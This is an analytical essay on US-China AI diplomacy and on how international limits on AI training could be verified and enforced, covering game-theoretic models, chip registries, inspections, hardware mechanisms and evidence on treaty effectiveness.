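The new US-China dialogue on AI has probably met once, depending on what counts as a meeting. The promise of a "next" exchange implies an earlier one, and on 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI, evidently not counting the Geneva talks of 2024. The September exchange was apparently part of the trade talks before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also places discussions of AI in those talks. But when a reporter asked on 8 October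 when the new dialogue would hold its first meeting, a foreign ministry spokesperson referred the question to other authorities, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

It is unclear whether officials held the session planned for November. The Korea Times suggested that the "next exchange" might mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. But five days after that meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due in November. The article proposed that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

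### Trump's objection to slowing down

In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

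This is a coherent position. The leading country loses very little by sharing a way to test models or warning a rival about an accident. It would lose more from a limit on training than the country behind would, because it would be giving up a race it expected to win. China has its own reason for suspicion, since the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

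### When the leader gains from a limit

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, built a simple model of this choice. Two rival powers can either keep an agreement to restrict dangerous AI or race. The model has four terms:

- *U*(*C*) is what the agreement is worth to each side if both keep it. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.
- *U*(*W*) is what winning the race is worth if no catastrophe happens. A value of 1.5 means that winning is worth half as much again as the agreement.
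- *P*(doom) is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a war or the loss of control over AI.
- *P*(*W* | *D*) is a state's chance of winning if it is the first to defect, meaning to break the agreement. For a state that never joined, it is simply the chance of winning the race.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state's expected payoff from racing is therefore *U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W* | *D*), and the state does better under the agreement if that is less than 1.

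Suppose the leading state has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race. Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for winning and 10 per cent as a reasonable minimum for the risk of catastrophe. Racing is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for joining an agreement, so the leader stays out. If it puts the risk at 20 per cent, racing is worth only 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it gains by joining. Joining becomes the better choice once the leader puts the risk above about 17 per cent.

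The answer depends heavily on how much the leader values winning. The table shows how high the risk of catastrophe must be before a state prefers the agreement.

| Value of winning | 50% chance of winning | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Any risk | 17% | 30% |
| 2 | Any risk | 38% | 47% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% | 65% |
| 5 | 60% | 75% | 79% |

If winning is worth 1.5, any risk above a third is enough to make the agreement better, even for a state certain to win. In general the threshold is 1 − 1/*U*(*W*). (Aarne and Petrie print it as 1/*U*(*W*), which does not follow from their own formula.)

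For comparison, the median researcher in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning specialists gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous than the future in general, and because it could also cause lesser catastrophes. Given these numbers, a president who thinks America is well ahead and the danger is small would be sensible to refuse a limit. A frightening accident or a Chinese model that erased the American lead could change that.

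China could also make concessions to secure the agreement. At a 10 per cent risk, the state that is behind can expect only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 from racing, so the agreement is worth 0.73 more to it. If it made concessions worth 0.1 to the leader, the leader would get 1.1 from the agreement and prefer it to racing. It might concede a larger share of the permitted chips, or something unrelated to AI, such as a reliable supply of rare earths. But such a bargain is possible only if the two sides' expected gains from racing add up to less than 2. If winning is worth 3 and the risk is 10 per cent, they add up to 2.7, and no concession can satisfy both.

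The model probably makes agreement look somewhat too easy. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government would rather lose to human rivals than be destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, then at a 20 per cent risk the leader's expected value from racing rises from 0.96 to 0.8 × (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 1.01, which is just enough to keep it out of an agreement. The model also treats each state as one person with a settled view of the odds, but people in the American government disagree about all of these numbers.

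### How good the checks need to be

By the same formula, if winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, secretly breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if it gives the cheater a better than 74 per cent chance of winning. Inspectors therefore only have to catch a serious violation before it produces a lead that large. Aarne and Petrie think rapid detection would keep the cheater's chance close to 50 per cent if the two rivals are evenly matched.

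A treaty needs better checks when the rivals are unequal. The leader facing a 20 per cent risk gained only 0.04 by joining. If a secret head start raised its chance of winning from 80 to 90 per cent, racing would again be worth 1.08 and the leader would do better by cheating. China would therefore have reason to demand stricter checks on the United States than an equal rival would need, and the United States would probably resist them because it would have more to hide.

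Some promises can't be checked as worded. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and other researchers that appeared five days after the Shenzhen meeting, discusses how to turn a general aim into concrete claims that someone could check. Inspectors could test the claim "No data centre on this list has trained a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP", but not a general aim such as "AI always remains under human control". Bessent's understanding on military decisions is closer to a general aim, because an outsider can hardly tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

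Shih and colleagues describe approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and note that some mechanisms are more mature than others. The next table gives a rough assessment of the main methods.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness in 2026 | What the rival might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing power a country has | Feasible for new chips, patchy for old ones | The size of the country's chip stock |
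| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | In use, without consent | Little that it could not find out already |
| Inspectors in data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | Good precedents in other industries | The site's layout and security |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a training run matches its records | Experiments on small models | Code and data, unless the site protects them |
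| Chip-level mechanisms | What a chip has been doing | Mostly designs, with some usable parts | Very little, if the design works |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether people are doing forbidden research | Usable now, but much weaker in closed societies | Possibly a great deal |

### Counting chips and watching buildings

Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Inspectors would start at the factories, of which there are very few, and follow each chip to its owner. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of the chips that one customer, Megaspeed, had bought.

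Small errors in the count matter because the total is so large. One per cent of the computing capacity Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026 is about 230,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent of full speed, these could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about nine weeks. A registry could show which country has more computing power and make a large diversion riskier, but governments would therefore need other evidence that no secret project exists.

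Satellite images are the most mature source of such evidence, but they allow only rough estimates of a data centre's capacity. The highest estimate for Horinger was almost four times the lowest. Power use provides a second estimate. A site with 10,000 H100s would draw about 14 megawatts, as much as many ordinary factories, so it would stand out less than the largest sites, which draw hundreds of megawatts. Neither method shows what the chips are computing.

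Governments could protect this kind of monitoring by treaty. From 1972 onwards, arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, allowed each side to watch the other with satellites and other "national technical means", and forbade interference with them. A similar clause for data centres would need no new technology and would reveal few secrets.

### Inspectors and repeated calculations

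Inspectors inside a data centre could compare its chips with the registry, seal equipment and check how operators have connected the machines. This would require few new methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. But those inspectors work for their own government, and neither the United States nor China has ever let the other station inspectors in its leading AI laboratories. Inspectors would also need the right to visit undeclared sites, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections.

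An inspector who can see that a data centre is in use still has to find out what it is computing. One way is to repeat part of the work. The developer would keep its code, its training data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals during training. The inspector would choose a few intervals at random, rerun the declared calculation from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether it produced the next saved copy.

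An inspector can check the records of a training run by repeating a small part of it. Suppose the run has 1,000 intervals and the records for 100 of them are false. An inspector who repeats 30 intervals, chosen at random, has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, using 3 per cent of the computation in the original run. Researchers have tried versions of this on small models. With large models, the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the United States and China would have to agree on how much difference to allow. They would also need a place to repeat the work where the inspector could see the result without taking away the code.

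### Chips that report on themselves

Aarne and Petrie's main proposal is for each AI chip to carry a small second processor inside a sealed case that disables the chip if someone opens it. In one version, this processor would only report what the chip had been doing. In another, it would block forbidden work.

If the chips only report how they are used, a government that abandoned the agreement would keep all its computing power and could start using it for banned AI development the same day. Chips that block banned uses would prevent this, but a government that discovered a flaw in them could gain a large advantage while its rival's chips were still restricted. It is hard to say which design is safer, and fear of such a flaw might deter governments from signing.

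Neither country would trust a chip that the other had designed alone. China could point to two American encryption standards that people have long suspected the National Security Agency of weakening. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two countries could design the security parts together and justify every choice to each other. Each country could also supply a security processor for the same device, which would shut down if the two processors gave different results. That might raise the cost of the security parts from about 5 per cent of the chip's price to about 10 per cent, which seems affordable.

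Officials from both sides would watch the factories, and testers would take some finished chips apart. If they examined a fraction *p* of all chips and a batch contained *n* altered ones, their chance of examining at least one altered chip would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they examined one chip in a thousand, that chance would be 63 per cent for 1,000 altered chips and 99.3 per cent for 5,000. Sampling therefore works best against cheating on a scale large enough to train a frontier model.

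Someone would also have to write the chips' rules and renew them. If the rules expired unless both governments approved an extension, either government could halt the other's AI industry by refusing. Aarne and Petrie consider a fallback in which chips with expired rules could still do ordinary work but not frontier research. They expect this to be very hard to build into early versions.

These mechanisms are the furthest from use. Open-source projects have produced some of the security components, but commercial chips rarely have protection designed to withstand a hostile government. Replacing old chips would also take years. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year, chips without the mechanism would still make up an eighth of it after three years, equal to the world's entire capacity at the start.

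### Finding forbidden research

A ban on research is even harder to check. Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, cites a finding that developing about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers who want to improve on the best models eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

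Scher lists 28 measures that could help, some of them not ready for use. Several rely on information from people. Inspectors could interview researchers, as chemical weapons inspectors already do with factory staff. Companies could have at least five employees from different divisions sign statements that no forbidden work was under way. Governments could run secure lines for whistleblowers and promise asylum to them and their families. They could also pay whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does. It gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Lie detectors look much less promising, because scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening.

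Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. Suppose each member of a hidden project has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. With 500 staff, the chance that at least one does is about 92 per cent. With 20 staff, it is under 10 per cent. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is unrealistic in a country where the police punish a defector's relatives. Whistleblowers would probably expose an American project sooner than a Chinese one, so Chinese leaders might accept this measure more readily.

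A ban could reduce research even where nobody could check compliance, because most companies and scientists obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The figure would be a poor guide to a secret government programme, whose staff would be following orders.

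AI's growing role in research complicates inspection further, because a company can make many copies of an AI researcher, and the copies are harder to find than people. But inspectors could read everything an AI researcher writes, which would raise legal and moral objections if the researcher were a person.

### What a check gives away

A country may refuse to undergo even a reliable check. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that governments seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because of the trade-off between transparency and security. Checks that reveal enough to reassure a rival may also help it attack or overtake the state being checked. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

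Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War, and in Iraq in the 1990s. UN inspectors in Iraq needed access to sites run by the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services, as newspapers reported in 1999. Iraq's complaint that the inspectors endangered its government was therefore partly true, though it also gave Iraq an excuse to hide things.

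AI has the same problem in a severe form. An inspection would reveal how a data centre is laid out and guarded, which would help anyone planning to sabotage it. States would have reason to fear this if they adopted the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Training code is even more sensitive, because an inspector who reads it may learn the methods that put a laboratory ahead of its rivals. A missile inspector can count warheads without learning how to build better ones.

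Technology can make verification less intrusive. During the Cold War, satellites let each superpower count the other's missile silos without entering its bases. Scher suggests that an AI system could read all of a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it found a violation. Both governments would have to trust that system and know that the company had given it all the code.

Until such tools work, how much the two governments can limit depends on what each will let the other see. They could verify a cap on the number of chips in each country with a registry, satellites and occasional visits, without reading any code. A cap on the size of training runs would require more intrusive inspections. A research ban like the one in MIRI's draft would require access to the laboratories' people and ideas, which is probably what either government would be least willing to allow. A cap on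 chips would therefore be the easiest of these agreements to check, but it would also go out of date the fastest, because limits on computing power weaken as algorithms improve.

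## How many countries each measure needs

A deal between the United States and China would be enough for some measures. Others fail if a single capable state stays outside, and some need cooperation from countries like Malaysia, which has no frontier AI companies but seems to lie on a smuggling route for chips.

| Measure | Who must take part | What one holdout can undo | Case that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
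| Incident notification | Any two states that want warnings | Only the warnings about its own accidents | The US-Soviet agreement of 1971 |
| Withholding chips | The few supplier states, with help from countries where smugglers buy | Nearly everything, if it makes or resells the best chips | Export controls on China since 2022 |
| Pressure by a patron | The patron, and anyone else who sells what it withholds | The threat, if the client can buy elsewhere | South Korea's French reprocessing plant |
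| Broad sanctions | The target's main trading partners | Most of the pressure, if it is the largest partner | China's trade with North Korea |
| Inspection | The state that inspectors visit | Everyone's view of its own sites | Iran after the 2025 strikes |
| Limits on training | Every state with enough chips | The whole purpose, if it finishes a dangerous system | North Korea's exit from the NPT |
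| Bans on research | Nearly every state where researchers could work | The limits on training, if its discoveries spread | The secret Soviet biological weapons programme |
| Limits on open-weight models | Every state with a strong developer, and later everyone with a copy | The limit on that model, permanently | North Korea's chatbot |
| Sabotage or force | One capable state, if others tolerate it | The attack, if it is willing to fight for the target | Attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 |

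No treaty has yet limited AI training, so North Korea's exit from the NPT is only the nearest comparison.

### What a few states can do

Two governments can run an incident channel because each gains from the other's warnings, whatever the rest of the world does. If France stayed out, the United States and China would miss only warnings about French accidents. But the channel needs both governments, so it stops working when either declines a call, as China's defence minister did in 2023.

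Withholding chips takes more states. The number depends on whether the suppliers make different things or compete to make the same thing. An advanced chip has to pass through every stage of production, so a refusal at one stage can be enough. The Netherlands alone could block a new leading-edge factory by refusing to sell it EUV machines. Memory is harder to withhold, because three companies in two countries make nearly all of it, and if two refuse a buyer, the third can still sell to it. Finished chips are the hardest to withhold, because anyone who owns some can resell them.

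Fortunately, a few companies own most of the chips. Five American firms held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *The Closing Window* recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. Governments would then have fewer owners to watch, though the data centres would have to check their customers much more carefully than some have.

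MIRI adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a state's stock of them becomes less useful every year if it can't buy new ones, though better algorithms partly make up for this.

A patron state can act alone when no other country offers what it withholds, as with the American alliance with South Korea. Otherwise, it needs the other suppliers to withhold it too.

For broad sanctions, each country's share of the target's trade matters more than the number of countries taking part. If a state does 90 per cent of its trade with one neighbour, all other governments together can cut off at most a tenth of it. Sanctions on a state that trades with dozens of partners need a much larger coalition, but one partner's refusal to join weakens them less.

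A single state can carry out sabotage or an air strike, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq in 1981. But other states have to tolerate the attack. They may need to open their airspace or bases, and they must be unwilling to fight for the target. Russia and China objected to the attacks on Iran but did not defend Iran. An attacker could not count on the same tolerance if it struck North Korea, which has had a defence treaty with China since 1961. Countries that took no part in the decision to attack may also suffer, as five Arab states did when Iran retaliated.

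### What one capable state can undo

Inspections require the consent of the state being inspected, but other ways of checking need less cooperation. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted methods for finding data centres by how much cooperation each requires. Satellites need none. Aircraft can capture more detail but need access to the airspace, and electricity records need help from the local power company. But a state that keeps inspectors out can still hide what its chips are computing.

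One country's refusal to admit inspectors can also lead others to refuse. The first refusal hides only that country's own sites, but its rivals may then ask why they should open theirs.

Limits on training work only if every state with enough chips observes them, which makes them a weakest-link measure. Few states have enough now. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. But the remaining 18 per cent is still a lot. Koopmanschap and Barten count roughly 20 million AI chips worldwide, and 18 per cent of those would be about 3.6 million. A training run on the scale of Grok 4 needs about 200,000 H100s for ten weeks. American companies probably own many of the chips outside both countries, which gives the United States some control over them.

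More states will soon have enough chips of their own. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists plans for data centres of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, almost 24 gigawatts in all. Companies may never build some of them. But one gigawatt could power about 700,000 H100s, which could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about three weeks.

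Each additional capable state makes the limit less reliable, even if every one of them is fairly trustworthy. Suppose each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to the limit for ten years, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* states keep to it is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 90 per cent for two states, 54 per cent for twelve and 13 per cent for forty. The 95 per cent figure is invented, and real governments' decisions would not be independent. A violation by one would tempt others to follow, while a frightening accident might make all of them more careful.

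The United States and China could do much of the recruiting. *The Closing Window* describes an agreement in which each brings in its allies, and warns that this would become harder if more countries stopped aligning with either. The states on the forecast's list already buy most of their AI chips from American companies, so the United States could offer or withhold chips to persuade them to join. India is the least certain to join, because it has a long record of refusing treaties it considers unequal. Scher and colleagues expect other states with real leverage over AI to join the council that the United States and China would run, but argue that an agreement with fewer parties can respond and change faster.

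A ban on research needs many more countries, because a state with few chips can still discover a method that developers anywhere could use. Researchers can also move, so MIRI proposes paying former AI developers to switch to safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. MIRI also thinks that a state short of computing power would need many years to offset the coalition's advantage by improving its algorithms. It may take less time if AI systems do much of the research.

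Suspicion alone could also weaken a research ban. A government that refuses to open its classified laboratories may have no secret AI programme, but its rivals have no good way to check. The same problem arose in the Cold War dispute over biological weapons.

Limits on open-weight models need only a few countries at first, since few have companies that can train a strong one. But users need only the best model that anybody publishes, so one government that lets its companies publish can defeat restraint by all the others. This is Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, under which one contributor can supply everyone, applied to a danger instead of a benefit. After a model is published, limits on it need a very large number of countries. Even if every government promised to delete its copies, *The Closing Window* points out that nobody knows how to verify that they had done so.

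### When dangerous AI needs fewer chips

These numbers hold only while dangerous systems need a lot of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how enforcement changes as that amount falls. They expect governments to remain able to supervise chips they already know about and to track new ones from the factory, but finding hidden data centres gets much harder. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts (roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s) in its test sample, but missed all four smaller ones.

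The number of sites to check also grows as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A 0.1-megawatt site, with about 100 H100 chips, fits in a shipping container.

Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 H100s to train today. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, 10,000 chips will do the same job in the same time after about two years, and 1,000 after about four. If it falls twentyfold a year, the same reductions will take nine and eighteen months. At $31,000 a chip, the chips' total cost would fall from $3.1 billion, which only rich states and large companies could easily pay, to $31 million, which almost any government could afford. A limit on training that once needed perhaps a dozen countries to sign would then need nearly 200.

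Once the buildings became too small to recognise, checks would have to move to the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of what the technology can deliver, finds that the international proposals it covers all depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on, such as meters inside the chip and cryptographic proof of what a training run did.

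If chipmaking spread to more countries, the supplier coalition would need more members. China is already becoming a necessary member. Other countries will probably take much longer, since new ways of making chips have historically needed decades to mature. A secret chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden data centres to fail before searches for hidden chip factories do.

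Even an agreement between two countries gets harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development by a leader and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower makes 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader and the rest through its own research. It has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so it would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped.

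If both countries pause, they keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The longer the follower waits, the less time it would need to catch up by cheating. After two years of the pause, a secret restart would bring it level with the leader in 5.7 months. The less warning the leader has, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating. Gan estimates that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the warning time falls below 6.9 months, about nineteen months into the pause. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would not be worth starting if it cost twice as much.

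If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan's dates are illustrative. Several of the inputs come from a scenario in which AI development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the model doesn't account for the secrets that inspections expose. But the direction of the result seems right, and it is a good argument for limiting the number of chips as well as how they are used, because growth in computing power shortens the warning time.

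### Why broad membership can matter anyway

Six governments could withhold most of the world's advanced chipmaking, and two could carry out most of a training limit. The other 180 or so might reasonably question their right to do so. Many states that the NPT did not allow to have nuclear weapons called it unfair that others could keep theirs. Argentina described the treaty as "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Argentina stayed out until 1995 and secretly built a uranium enrichment plant before joining.

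A ban on superintelligence that applied to every country would be fairer in one respect. MIRI's draft would stop the superpowers from building superintelligence too, and MIRI contrasts this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep a technology away from dangerous hands. This answers part of Argentina's complaint, but the United States and China would still start with all the seats on the council and far more chips than anyone else.

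Legitimacy also has practical uses. Smuggled chips pass through ports where customs officers decide whether to open a container, and a government is more likely to care about a rule it helped make. Broad membership can also get around a veto, as it did when the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention let inspectors name the attackers in Syria. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the arms control specialist Robert Einhorn credits the NPT with creating a norm against the spread of nuclear weapons, along with export controls, inspections and a threat of sanctions. An exporter can refuse a sale more easily when nearly every country has accepted that norm.

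The 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, is a good test of how much legitimacy can achieve without the most powerful states. Most of the world joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. *Changing History*, a study of the campaign behind the treaty, finds that it created a model and momentum for controls on other weapons, such as cluster munitions. Large sceptical states had some success in narrowing those later agreements. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never been bound by it. A broad AI treaty without the United States and China might influence companies and public opinion in the same way, and would probably be as fragile.

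Including more governments means longer negotiations and often weaker terms. To avoid this, the few states that a measure needs can start it themselves, while promising the others help and some say over the rules when they join. The Montreal Protocol grew roughly this way, although its founders had much less to give up than states limiting AI would.

### Evidence from 224 studies of treaties

All these lessons come from a small number of cases, and anyone choosing cases can end up with the lesson they wanted. For a broader check, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and their colleagues synthesized the statistical research on whether treaties achieve their aims, in a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They went through about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, as Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Eighty-two of these gave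 enough detail for the team to convert their results to a common scale and pool them. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no statistically significant effect on average. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, could make treaties in these weaker fields more effective. Enforcement was the only design feature studied that was associated with better results in these fields. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such benefit.

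This fits the case of North Korea, where governments failed to act on what inspectors found. An AI treaty would still need inspectors, since governments cannot fairly punish a violation they have not found.

Trade agreements worked with or without formal enforcement, probably because a country that closes its market can expect its partners to close theirs. The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to create a similar incentive for solving an environmental problem.

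The synthesis also gives some support to starting small. Treaties from smaller negotiations tended to have larger effects, and Poirier told Nautilus that those with fewer than about five countries did better than those with hundreds. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that countries in large negotiations weaken the text until everyone can accept it. But small groups may also do better because they take on easier problems or already agree. The Montreal Protocol worked even though every country in the world is a party to it.

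The synthesis has serious limits for arms control. It covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out nearly all the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it would leave out a deal between the United States and China. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), the research plan, shows that the project began as a study of health and the conditions that affect it. Armed conflict counts as one of those conditions, but whether a treaty prevented a weapon from existing is a different question from whether it improved people's health.

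Hoffman and colleagues also expected to find no randomised trials, because nobody can assign treaties to countries at random. Without random assignment, the selection problem in studies of the NPT arises here too, because governments that accept strong enforcement may already intend to comply. Selection can also make enforcement look less effective than it is, if negotiators include penalties mainly when they expect cheating. CSIS says the NPT's effect on the spread of nuclear weapons may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", one that no statistical method can settle with the available data.

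Studies can also miss effects that exist. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have studied many treaties too little to detect a benefit, but still conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort if they lack enforcement. For arms control, their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A security treaty that prevented one nuclear war in fifty years would be enormously valuable, but its effect might not show up in yearly averages.

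Averages could also make an AI treaty look better than it was. If a treaty stopped nine of ten governments from building superintelligence, a statistical study would rate the treaty a great success, even if the tenth government went on to build it.
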